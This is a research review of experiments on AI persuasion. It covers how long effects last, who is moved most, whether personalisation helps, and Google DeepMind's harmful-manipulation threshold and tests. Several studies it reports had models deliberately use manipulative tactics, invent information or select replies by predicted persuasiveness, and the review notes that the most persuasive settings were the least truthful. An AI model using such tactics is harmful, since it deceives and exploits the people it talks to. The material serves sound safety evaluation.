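The persuadees in these experiments earned about £12 an hour, and a typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. Canvassers normally have to get a stranger to stop or open the door before they can start persuading. Because the persuadees were paid to take part, the experiments did not test this skill, at which professionals may well beat an AI. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them.

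Some observers think that if the laboratory results mattered, their effects would already be visible outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere can use these models, and finds no evidence that the models are persuading people on a large scale. Linch gives real-world impressions more weight than the experiments and places current AI between the median person and the median professional. But his definition of persuasion is broader and includes building relationships and creating mass movements, which a 14-minute conversation cannot test.

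The missing evidence is a fairly weak reason to doubt that AI's lead over experts carries over to ordinary life. Persuasion is hard to detect without a control group, and even in randomised trials of human campaigning, researchers have struggled to distinguish a small effect from none.

An effect as large as the laboratory ones would be much easier to detect. On a yes/no measure that splits people evenly, a trial would need roughly 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point effect, if everyone had the conversation. If only a quarter of the people contacted took part, the average effect across everyone contacted would fall to 1.25 points, and the trial would need about 25,000 people in each group. Using a placebo conversation like those in the canvassing studies would avoid most of that increase.

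## How much of the effect remains after weeks or months

Nearly all the AI results so far come from ratings that people gave within minutes of the conversation. Human campaigns can look persuasive at that point and have no detectable effect a few weeks later, so an evaluator also needs to know how long AI persuasion lasts. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found that few studies had followed up with participants. The longest follow-up since then is in the expert trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, and covers both human and AI persuaders.

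### The expert trial, five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their persuadees to a new survey. Of those who had discussed British policies, 2,782 (about 69%) took part. They rated the same statements again, typically about ten months after the conversation. The table gives the results in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| When people gave their ratings | AI's effect | Human persuaders' effect | AI's lead | AI's effect divided by humans' |
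|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 12.9 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |

The first row includes only people who returned, so it differs slightly from the results for the full sample. The AI's remaining effect has a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The interval for the human persuaders is −1.1 to 1.9, so their effect is no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over them is small but statistically significant (0.5 to 2.4).

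Even a small effect after so long is evidence that the original results weren't just demand effects, because people who had only been trying to please the researchers would have had little reason to give the same answer months later.

Almost a third of the persuadees didn't return, but people who had talked to an AI returned at the same rate as people who had talked to a human. The two groups could still have differed in who returned, so the researchers reweighted the sample and, as in the main trial, recalculated the AI's lead under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people. The AI still led in both checks. The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up, but they analysed it with the statistical models they had preregistered for the main trial, which limited their freedom to choose a method that gave a flattering result.

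In the donation experiment's follow-up, about four and a half months later, persuadees received another £1 and decided again how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect this time, and the difference between them was 1.4 percentage points (−2.2 to 5.0), compared with 14.7 on the day of the conversation. The experiment therefore found no lasting habit of giving after one conversation. The charity still keeps the first donations, so this matters more to a fundraiser seeking monthly donors than to one seeking single donations.

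### Why a ratio misleads when effects are small

Between the two surveys, the AI's lead over humans fell by almost three-quarters, while the ratio of the AI's effect to the human effect more than doubled. The ratio grew because the human effect had almost disappeared.

Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any AI at least three times as persuasive as human experts. This AI would fall below the threshold right after the conversation, when it had moved opinion by 12.9 points, but exceed it ten months later, when 1.9 points remained.

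The later ratio of the AI's effect to the human effect is also extremely uncertain. If the AI's lead is 1.5 points and the true human effect is also 1.5, the AI's effect is 3.0 and the ratio is 2. If the human effect is only 0.1, the AI's effect is 1.6 and the ratio is 16. Both fit the reported intervals. The data put no upper limit on the ratio, because it keeps growing as the human effect approaches zero and is undefined at zero.

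A threshold stated as a difference avoids this problem but must specify when to measure the effect. If the threshold were a 5-point lead over experts, an AI would meet it on the day of the conversation but not ten months later. The right time to measure depends on the harm. A scammer needs the victim to stay convinced until the money has gone, while someone trying to change a country's attitude to immigration needs the effect to last for years.

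The share of an effect that remains is also a ratio and needs similar caution. The AI may still be ahead only because its initial effect was larger, not because its persuasion lasts longer. The AI kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders kept 5%, but if both had kept 15%, the remaining human effect would be 1.1 points and the AI's lead would be 0.8 points, both also within the intervals.

Hackenburg and colleagues saw a reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster. Earlier research suggests that people keep a new opinion for less time if they haven't examined the arguments closely, and the AI's long, rapid messages may have given participants less chance to do so. The follow-up showed no sign of faster fading.

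### Follow-ups without human persuaders

Three earlier projects followed up with people after they talked to an AI, but had no human persuaders for comparison. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump during the 2024 presidential campaign.

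| Study | What the AI tried to change | Immediate effect (0 to 100 scale) | Delay | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 16.8 | 2 months | No significant decline |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Opinions on UK issues | About 9 | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Preference between Harris and Trump | 2 to 3 | Over a month | About 34% |
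| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Opinions on UK policies | 12.9 | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The conspiracy study has the most durable result. Participants gave their reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, and the AI responded to those reasons in a conversation of about eight minutes. Belief fell by about 20% of its starting level. In the first of two experiments, the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. When they assumed that the 14% who hadn't completed the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points.

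These figures come from the original article, whose data have since been corrected. In June 2026, *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, in which Phelan wrote that the researchers had reported applying their screening rules inconsistently and finding a coding error that added stray rows to the public data. The researchers said a corrected analysis gave results of similar size and the same statistical significance. In September, Costello and colleagues released the corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. Their summary still describes a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months.

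Other experiments support the immediate effect. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) and *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) also found the reduction, although both teams included members of the original one. The evidence that the effect lasts two months is weaker because it comes mainly from the first experiment, which has 748 people in the corrected data.

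The figure from the 19-model study describes only GPT-4o, so we can't tell from it whether the other models' effects last as long. If the AI's immediate effect was about 9 points, between 3 and 4 points remained after a month.

The voter result is the hardest to interpret, because the 34% doesn't come from comparing the randomised groups. Lin and colleagues measured how far each person's rating moved during the conversation and how much of that movement remained over a month later. This includes people who moved away from the AI's candidate, and some of the movement may have had nothing to do with the AI's arguments. The researchers argue that other influences are unlikely to explain a change over about eight minutes. When they assumed that the 16% who didn't return had reverted completely, the 34% fell to 25%.

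They chose this method because it can detect a fading effect with fewer people. In their simulations, it detected a lasting effect 85% of the time, compared with 41% for a direct comparison of the groups. In the real data, the direct comparison gave a remaining effect of 26% of the original, which was close to the other estimates but not significantly different from zero.

Voting intentions show how noisy the direct comparison is. Straight after the conversation, support for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who had heard the case for her than among those who had heard the case for Trump, and the gap was still 3.0 points at the follow-up. The equivalent gap in support for Trump fell from 2.2 points to almost nothing. This contrast is more likely to be due to chance than to a real difference in how long the effects of the two candidates' arguments last.

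### Why some effects last longer

One possible explanation is that the AI corrected a factual belief in the conspiracy study and changed an opinion in the others. Someone who learns that a piece of evidence for their theory is false can remember that conclusion even after forgetting the details. An opinion on the pension age depends on weighing several considerations, and the ones the AI raised may lose influence as people stop thinking about them.

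In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, an AI talked to people who believed conspiracy theories about an assassination attempt on Trump. When a second attempt took place two months later, those people were half as likely as the control group to believe conspiracy theories about it. The researchers think the AI supplied facts and also encouraged more careful thinking.

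But the effects of factual corrections can fade too. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* withdraws an earlier claim that fact-checks from the 2020 American election still had a detectable effect after more than two weeks, but keeps the finding of an effect after one week. A fact-check is the same for every reader, whereas the AI in the conspiracy study responded to each person's own reasons, so how long an effect lasts may depend as much on the conversation as on the kind of belief.

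Studies differ partly because they measure effects after different delays, and short follow-ups can make effects look permanent. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether talking to an AI could make 400 people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The measured effect was the same after 14 days, but the uncertainty interval is wide enough to allow for a loss of about half. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the effect on moral judgments was slightly larger after two weeks than at first, but the study had only about 50 participants, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

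Comparing the two British studies suggests that most of the fading happens early. If an effect lost 60% of its remaining size every month, as GPT-4o's did in the first month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months. For the newer models, 14% of the effect remained. Either their effects are more durable or the decline slows after the first few weeks. Asking the same people after a week, a month and ten months would show which.

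How much of the effect remains also depends on what people hear afterwards. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue both for and against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure what to believe. The AI raised belief when it argued for a theory, but a later correction reversed the effect. Voters in a presidential campaign hear opposing arguments every day, while someone who has given up an obscure conspiracy theory may never hear it defended again. None of the follow-ups described here separates the effect of opposing messages from ordinary forgetting. Doing so would require randomly assigning some people to hear the other side during the delay.

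### What fading means for the danger

On the simplest reading, fading makes a single conversation less worrying. An effect of 1.9 points after ten months is small for a conversation that people were paid to have, and laboratory results measured within minutes greatly overstate how far AI could permanently shift a society's opinions. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the voter study, more cautiously treats the one-third of the effect that remained after a month as evidence against the objection that the initial shifts in opinion were too volatile to matter.

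For an election, though, the effect only has to exist on the day people vote, because the result stands even if their opinions later drift back. Conversations arguing for Harris raised the share of people intending to vote for her by 2.1 percentage points. If intentions turned into votes, 1,000 conversations on the eve of the election would win her about 21 votes. The same conversations a month earlier would win her about 7 if a third of the effect remained on election day.

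Because the effect fades, timing favours AI over human campaigners. Canvassers may need months to reach their voters, and much of the effect on the first voters will have faded by polling day. An AI system could hold all its conversations in the last weekend, if enough people agreed to talk.

A chatbot can also repeat its arguments. Suppose each conversation moves opinion by 10 points, 40% of any effect remains a month later, and effects add up. With one conversation a month, the effect just after each conversation would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and would level off at 10 / (1 − 0.4) = 16.7. From then on, the effect would fall to 6.7 points before each conversation and return to 16.7 after it, so repetition would sustain the shift in opinion but not keep increasing it.

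That calculation probably makes the AI look more persuasive than it is, because it assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. People may learn less from facts they have already heard, or tire of the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments on whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. Getting people to have those conversations is also an obstacle. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation.

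## Differences between people and the value of targeting

Nearly all the results so far are averages over hundreds of persuadees. An average doesn't show whether the conversations moved everyone slightly or a few people a lot, and these two outcomes can pose very different dangers.

Suppose one AI system moves everyone by 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale, while another moves 5% of people by 40 points and has no effect on the rest. Both have an average effect of 2 points (0.05 × 40 = 2), and they might do similar damage in a referendum. If opinions are spread evenly across the scale, the first system moves 2% of people past the midpoint. The second moves about 3% past it, assuming everyone it affects starts at 60 or below and so has room to rise by 40.

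Suppose both systems are selling a fraudulent investment. Everyone starts with 40 points of trust in it and would hand over their savings if their trust reached 75. The first system raises everyone's trust to 42, so nobody hands over any money. The second raises the trust of 5% of people to 80, so in a town of 10,000, 500 people lose their savings.

### Why individual effects are hidden

A researcher can't know how far a conversation moved one person, because that would require the person's later rating both with and without the conversation, and only one of those exists. Someone who goes from 40 to 55 after talking to an AI might have drifted to 45 anyway. A control group lets the researcher estimate the average rating without the conversation, but not what any individual's rating would have been.

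Researchers can estimate the effect separately in subgroups, such as supporters and opponents of a policy, because random assignment also makes people comparable within each subgroup. But the estimates get noisier as the subgroups get smaller. In the invented trial, which had 500 people in each group, the margin of error was ±3.1 points. For a subgroup with 100 people on each side of the comparison, it would be ±6.9 points.

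An interaction test checks whether two subgroup effects differ by more than chance would explain. Researchers need it because a significant effect among women and a non-significant one among men doesn't show that the effect was larger among women. If the invented trial were split into two equal subgroups, the margin for the difference between their effects would be ±6.2, twice the margin for the overall effect. Halving the margin for the difference would take four times as many people.

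Both methods can find only differences that correlate with something the researchers recorded. If the 5% who move 40 points are equally common among men and women, young and old, and left and right, every subgroup will show an average effect of 2 points.

They may still show up in the spread of the answers. If an AI moved everyone equally, ratings would be as spread out as in the control group. In the invented trial, the spread is 15 points after accounting for people's first ratings. Moving a random 5% of people by 40 points would raise it to about 17, and 500 people per group would usually be enough to detect the increase. But an equal spread doesn't prove that everyone moved equally, because the spread can stay the same or shrink if the people who would otherwise have ended up lowest move the most.

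### Who moves further

In the expert trial, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded affected the AI's lead over human persuaders. After they corrected for the number of tests, only prior agreement with the statement and knowledge of the issue did. The lead was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of prior agreement and 3.7 for those at the 75th. It was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more. When they divided people into 49 subgroups, the AI had a significant lead in 45.

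Part of the difference between people who already agree and those who don't may come from the scale, which leaves people who already agree less room to move. If an AI would move people by 13 points on a 100-point scale and a human by 8, the AI's lead is 5 points with someone who starts at 30. Someone who starts at 90 can rise by only 10, so the lead shrinks to 2.

Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The overall gap was 16.5 percentage points. A gap this large is consistent with a lead of only 5 or 6 points on the agreement scale, because someone who moves from 45 to 55 counts as converted. Some opponents would also have switched after a neutral chat, so the gap measures the AI's advantage over humans more reliably than the 48%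 measures its total effect.

These results mostly fit an older finding about human persuasion. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021), a draft of a book on survey experiments, argues that a persuasive message shifts the average opinion of opposing groups in the same direction and by a similar amount. Arguments for immigration, for example, slightly raise support among both its supporters and its opponents. The book argues against the theory of motivated reasoning, which holds that people twist unwelcome evidence to suit their existing beliefs and may end up holding those beliefs more strongly. The website for the published book (Coppock, 2022) calls this backfire response "rare to nonexistent".

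Twelve of the 14 characteristics in the expert trial made no detectable difference to the AI's lead, which is roughly what Coppock's theory would suggest. Prior agreement is an apparent exception, but Coppock points out that measured effects can differ between groups even when the underlying changes are equal.

His theory is about group averages, though. If 5% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans moved 40 points and nobody else moved, the two parties would still move in parallel. The theory gives reason to think that persuasion doesn't drive groups further apart, but it doesn't rule out that a few people in each group respond very strongly.

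### What makes an AI more persuasive

If most people respond to the same arguments, a persuader can gain more by improving the arguments than by tailoring them to each listener. The 2025 British study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared the two approaches in three experiments with 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, which gave 76,977 responses. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about each participant. The table shows how many points each change added to the persuasive effect, on a scale from 0 to 100.

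| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, AI companies' own versions | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
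| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The figure for computing power describes a trend across 17 models. The trend held for the open models, which the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way, but it was not reliable among the models that AI companies had finished training themselves. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both thought to be considerably larger, moved them by 10.5 and 9.1. In an earlier experiment with single messages from 24 models, larger models had only a small advantage, according to Bocconi University, and it disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether the messages were coherent and on topic.

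The two versions of GPT-4o probably differed only in their post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training on large amounts of text. The gap between them was slightly bigger than the 3.2 points the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

They also tried two kinds of post-training themselves. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations had no significant effect on persuasion. The second method worked better. It used a separate model, called a reward model, trained to predict how far each reply would move the persuadee. At every turn, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to move the persuadee most. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A regulator who tested only the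 largest models would miss a system like this.

The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the AI to provide facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions to use deep canvassing or to appeal to the person's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Deep canvassing has some of the best evidence for lasting persuasion by humans, and the researchers acknowledge that its poor result here may reflect how AI systems carry it out.

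The most persuasive settings tended to be the least truthful. An AI with web search checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and rated 81% of them accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated only 62% of claims accurate when the model was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

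To estimate what a determined persuader could achieve, the researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of settings. These had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed, the effect was 26.1 points. About 30% of the AI's claims in these conversations were inaccurate. Relying on the overall average would underestimate what a campaign could do with the best settings.

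### Why personalisation has added so little

The British study tested three kinds of personalisation. Some models received the participant's first rating and their explanation for it. Others were trained on conversations that also included nine details such as age, education and political party. In the third version, the reward model used the same information to choose between replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the effect without it. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

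Written messages have given similar results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested microtargeting, the tailoring of political messages to data about individuals, on 8,587 people. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words using up to nine personal details. Messages tailored to the reader moved opinion by 4.8 points, messages tailored to the wrong details by 3.1, and untailored messages by 6.2. The gap between tailored and untailored messages was not significant overall, but on two of the four issues the untailored ones were significantly more persuasive. Each extra detail about the reader added 0.13 points, which was also not significant.

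*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for microtargeted messages over a single generic one. The GPT-4 debates are harder to interpret because GPT-4 significantly outperformed human debaters only when it knew personal details about its opponent, yet its results with and without those details did not differ significantly. In the Reddit experiment, the AI did almost equally well with and without personal details.

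Targeting can only help if different messages work best for different people. Suppose message A moves young people by 10 points and old people by 8, while message B moves them by 6 and 7. Each message's effect depends on age, but A works better for both groups, so knowing someone's age doesn't help in choosing between them. Now suppose A moves young people by 10 points and old people by 6, and B does the reverse. If the groups are the same size, sending everyone the same message would have an average effect of 8 points, and choosing by age would raise it to 10.

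Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest arguments on their issues may appeal to most people, and that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe or relied on stereotypes that put readers off. In conversation, a profile may add even less, because the people being persuaded explain their views as they go and the AI can respond to them. The British study therefore measures how much personal data adds to a conversation that is already partly tailored.

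Other experiments have found a benefit from targeting. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found a small advantage for adverts tailored to people's personalities. They estimated that better matching could persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. But they counted participants as persuaded if they rated an advert's persuasiveness above the middle of the scale. Their estimate also compares well-matched adverts with poorly matched ones, whereas a campaign could instead use its best generic advert, which would be harder to beat. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, concluded from three studies that the advantage may be difficult to remove where it exists.

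*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) describes two donation experiments. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in the experiment where people wrote for their own demographic group, but not in the one where they had to write for several groups. Appeals personalised to the wrong group did worse than both generic and correctly personalised ones. Whether personalisation helps or harms may depend on how well the writer understands the reader.

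### Thin data and willing adults

A short list of demographic facts is a weak test of what personal data could do. A chatbot that someone has used for a year may have information about their health, debts, family arguments and fears. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with critics that their own experiment didn't rule out AI benefiting from personalisation, and said that the result might be a lower bound on the benefit.

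In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationship advice with a chatbot every day for five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long survey, and the third's had no personal information. Personalisation made no difference to how close people felt to the chatbot or how many of its impossible suggestions they accepted in a test on the last day. People whose chatbot received the summaries accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions (0.17 SD), but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis or corrected it for multiple comparisons.

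After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to follow its advice than people without one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a machine that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive. The experiment is evidence against a large, automatic effect of memory on trust, but the chatbot had at most four earlier conversations to draw on and wasn't trying to change anyone's mind. In a pilot, the chatbot had sometimes made conversations more emotional, so the researchers changed its instructions to prevent this, which someone using AI to manipulate people would have no reason to do.

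Physical signals are another kind of personal data. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual reality headset. In half the conversations, the model received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size. People moved towards its position in 53% of these conversations and 26% of the others. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, or about 10 points out of 100, but the interval runs from 1 to 18 points. Along with the data, the model received extra instructions to work out the person's state and choose a suitable tone. These instructions could explain some or all of the difference.

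The choice of participants is a separate limitation. Both British trials recruited English-speaking adults who had signed up for paid research and passed a check on their writing or engagement. The trials may have screened out people who were confused or in distress. The effect on a typical participant may be a poor guide to the effect on somebody who is lonely, grieving or desperate for money. Researchers also cannot ethically test whether an AI could persuade such a person to do something harmful.

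Personal data can also help a persuader decide whom to approach, a benefit these experiments weren't designed to test because they personalise messages for randomly chosen people. If a scammer could identify the 5% of people who would move by 40 points, 1,000 conversations with them would have the same total effect as 20,000 with people chosen at random, even with an identical script. The abortion rights group in Oregon did something similar when it wrote only to voters who already shared its position.

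### Measuring the most affected people

For harms such as fraud, radicalisation or self-harm, the people who respond most strongly matter more than the average. Evaluators could choose a large change in advance, such as 30 points, and count how many people in each group moved at least that far towards the persuader's position. They could do this without knowing the effect on any individual.

Suppose 6% of people who talk to an AI move that far, compared with 3% of those who talk to a human and 1% of the control group. Only 1% would have moved that far anyway, so the AI caused at least 5% to do so, and humans caused at least 2%. The true figures could be higher, because persuasion may also have stopped some people from moving that far. On this measure, the AI's effect is more than double the human baseline of 2%, although the difference between their average effects could be small.

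Such a test is feasible, since telling 6% from 3% with an 80% chance of success takes about 750 people in each group, and the expert trial had about 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders. The percentage of opponents who changed sides is less useful for this purpose, because it includes people who only crossed the midpoint.

A count of large changes also has weaknesses: it depends on the chosen cutoff, it uses less of the data than an average does, and people with firm opinions on pensions might still be easy to defraud. The average is usually the better measure for election influence, where many small changes can add up. For fraud, evaluators would do better to compare large changes and recruit people who seem susceptible, while trying to persuade them of something harmless or helpful. The conspiracy theory experiments, for example, recruited believers and gave them reasons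 to doubt.

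## Google DeepMind's baseline without AI

Google DeepMind sets its danger threshold for manipulation by how much harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. If a fraud ring would take £10 million from its victims without AI and £13 million with it, the added harm is £3 million. The figure is the same whether the AI is more convincing than the ring's best caller or only lets the ring make more calls.

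### The harmful manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google still calls the harmful manipulation level exploratory and says it may change substantially. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its conversations with people, and if this would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google defines "additional" in a footnote as relative to a baseline without generative AI.

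The wording is narrower than OpenAI's old levels. People must act differently, not just change their opinions. The level covers people who interact with the model, so it seems to leave out leaflets or fake news articles that a model writes for someone else to distribute. A model could out-persuade every human and stay below the level if the choices it influenced did little damage. It could also reach the level while persuading less well than a person.

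Comparing each new model only with the last one can hide a steady rise in risk. A fixed baseline helps with this problem, but it can return when Google decides whether to release a model that has reached the level. Google may then take into account what other public models can do. If a rival offers similar abilities with weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk.

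Google recommends protecting models at this level against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals, but not with measures that would slow innovation much. It reasons that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. OpenAI also pointed to society's role, but drew a different conclusion and stopped tracking persuasion.

### Persuasion, manipulation and how to measure them

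*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's tests for this risk. It treats manipulation as one form of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and works only if these hold up when the listener examines them. Manipulation bypasses the listener's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

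By this definition, a doctor who uses invented statistics to frighten a patient into taking a medicine has manipulated the patient, even if the medicine is needed. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's public summary of the research, defines harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices, which would exclude the doctor. Akbulut and colleagues deal with such cases by separating process harm, which is damage to someone's ability to decide for themselves, from outcome harm, which is any harm to them that results from the decision.

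Google DeepMind measures process harm through propensity, the share of a model's messages in which an AI judge finds at least one of eight manipulative tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, vilifying an out-group, sowing doubt about the people and institutions around someone, and sowing doubt about that person's own perceptions.

Google DeepMind uses efficacy as a stand-in for outcome harm. Efficacy is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour compared with people who had no AI, and it counts every change, including those that honest arguments produce. Google DeepMind relies mainly on efficacy to decide whether a model is near its threshold, because the threshold concerns what someone misusing the model could achieve.

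### Nine studies in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model in late 2025, on 10,101 people from crowdwork websites in the UK, the US and India. They ran three studies in each country, on public policy, finance and health. In each study, they randomly assigned participants to three groups of about equal size, one without AI and two with it.

The group without AI turned over six cards on a screen. The arguments on the cards favoured one side, so this group was also exposed to persuasion. The policy cards purportedly summarised opinions from Google search results, the finance cards gave analysts' views of two investment funds, and the health cards quoted a made-up focus group's reviews of two food supplements.

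Participants in the two AI conditions chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. In both, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one, they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they named no tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent information.

Everyone recorded an opinion from 0 to 100 before and after. In the finance studies, the number showed how they would divide a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one. Participants then had two chances to act on their final view. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (£3 in the UK) to a campaign group. In the finance and health studies, they could ask to consult an adviser. Finance participants could also stake an extra £1 on their chosen investments, and health participants could give up part of their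 bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and debriefed everyone at the end.

The table shows the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. "Strengthened" means someone who started neutral or on the promoted side moved at least halfway to that end of the scale. "Flipped" means someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

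| Outcome | Cards | AI given only a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47 | 55* | 56* |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31 | 46* | 49* |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34 | 39* | 40* |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17 | 42* | 49* |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35 | 62* | 65* |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
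| Finance: invested the bonus | 52 | 60* | 62* |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58 | 50* | 59 |
| Health: belief flipped | 46 | 41 | 55* |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Beliefs changed more than behaviour. In finance, the AI that used manipulative tactics flipped the beliefs of 30 more people in every hundred than the cards did, but only 10 more invested their bonus. In health, neither AI condition had a detectable effect on behaviour, and the AI given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health made it stick closely to its instructions. Participants in the health studies found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable than those in the other studies did.

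The researchers report their results as odds ratios. The largest, 4.76, is for strengthening beliefs in finance, mainly because the finance cards were so ineffective. In finance, the AI strengthened the beliefs of 49% of people, a lower share than in policy (56%) or health (59%). The tasks differ too much to compare these percentages strictly, but the ratio clearly depends on how persuasive the cards are as well as on the AI.

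### More manipulation without much more persuasion

In the policy studies, 30.3% of the AI's messages contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for such tactics, compared with 8.8% when they hadn't. This more than threefold increase made no significant difference to any policy outcome. The instruction to manipulate did help in a few other cases, such as on both belief measures in health.

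In the policy studies, much of the AI's lead over the cards probably came from ordinary arguments or from the attention that a conversation demands. A high efficacy score is then weak evidence of the "manipulative capabilities" named in Google's threshold, because it could equally come from a model that explains things well.

Some tactics may backfire. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the AI appealed to guilt or fear, and more often where it vilified an out-group or sowed doubt about their sources of information. But the researchers didn't randomise individual tactics, and the AI may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. The counts are also uncertain, because the AI judge was correct about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult ones.

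Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons pooled the card and AI groups, so they don't establish that the AI's advantage over the cards varied by country. The differences could reflect a greater general willingness to sign petitions or spend a bonus.

### The world that the cards stand for

The cards are a much narrower baseline than the one in Google's footnote. A world without generative AI still has salespeople, canvassers, con artists and call centres. Someone who wanted to manipulate voters or investors could hire them instead of relying on six cards.

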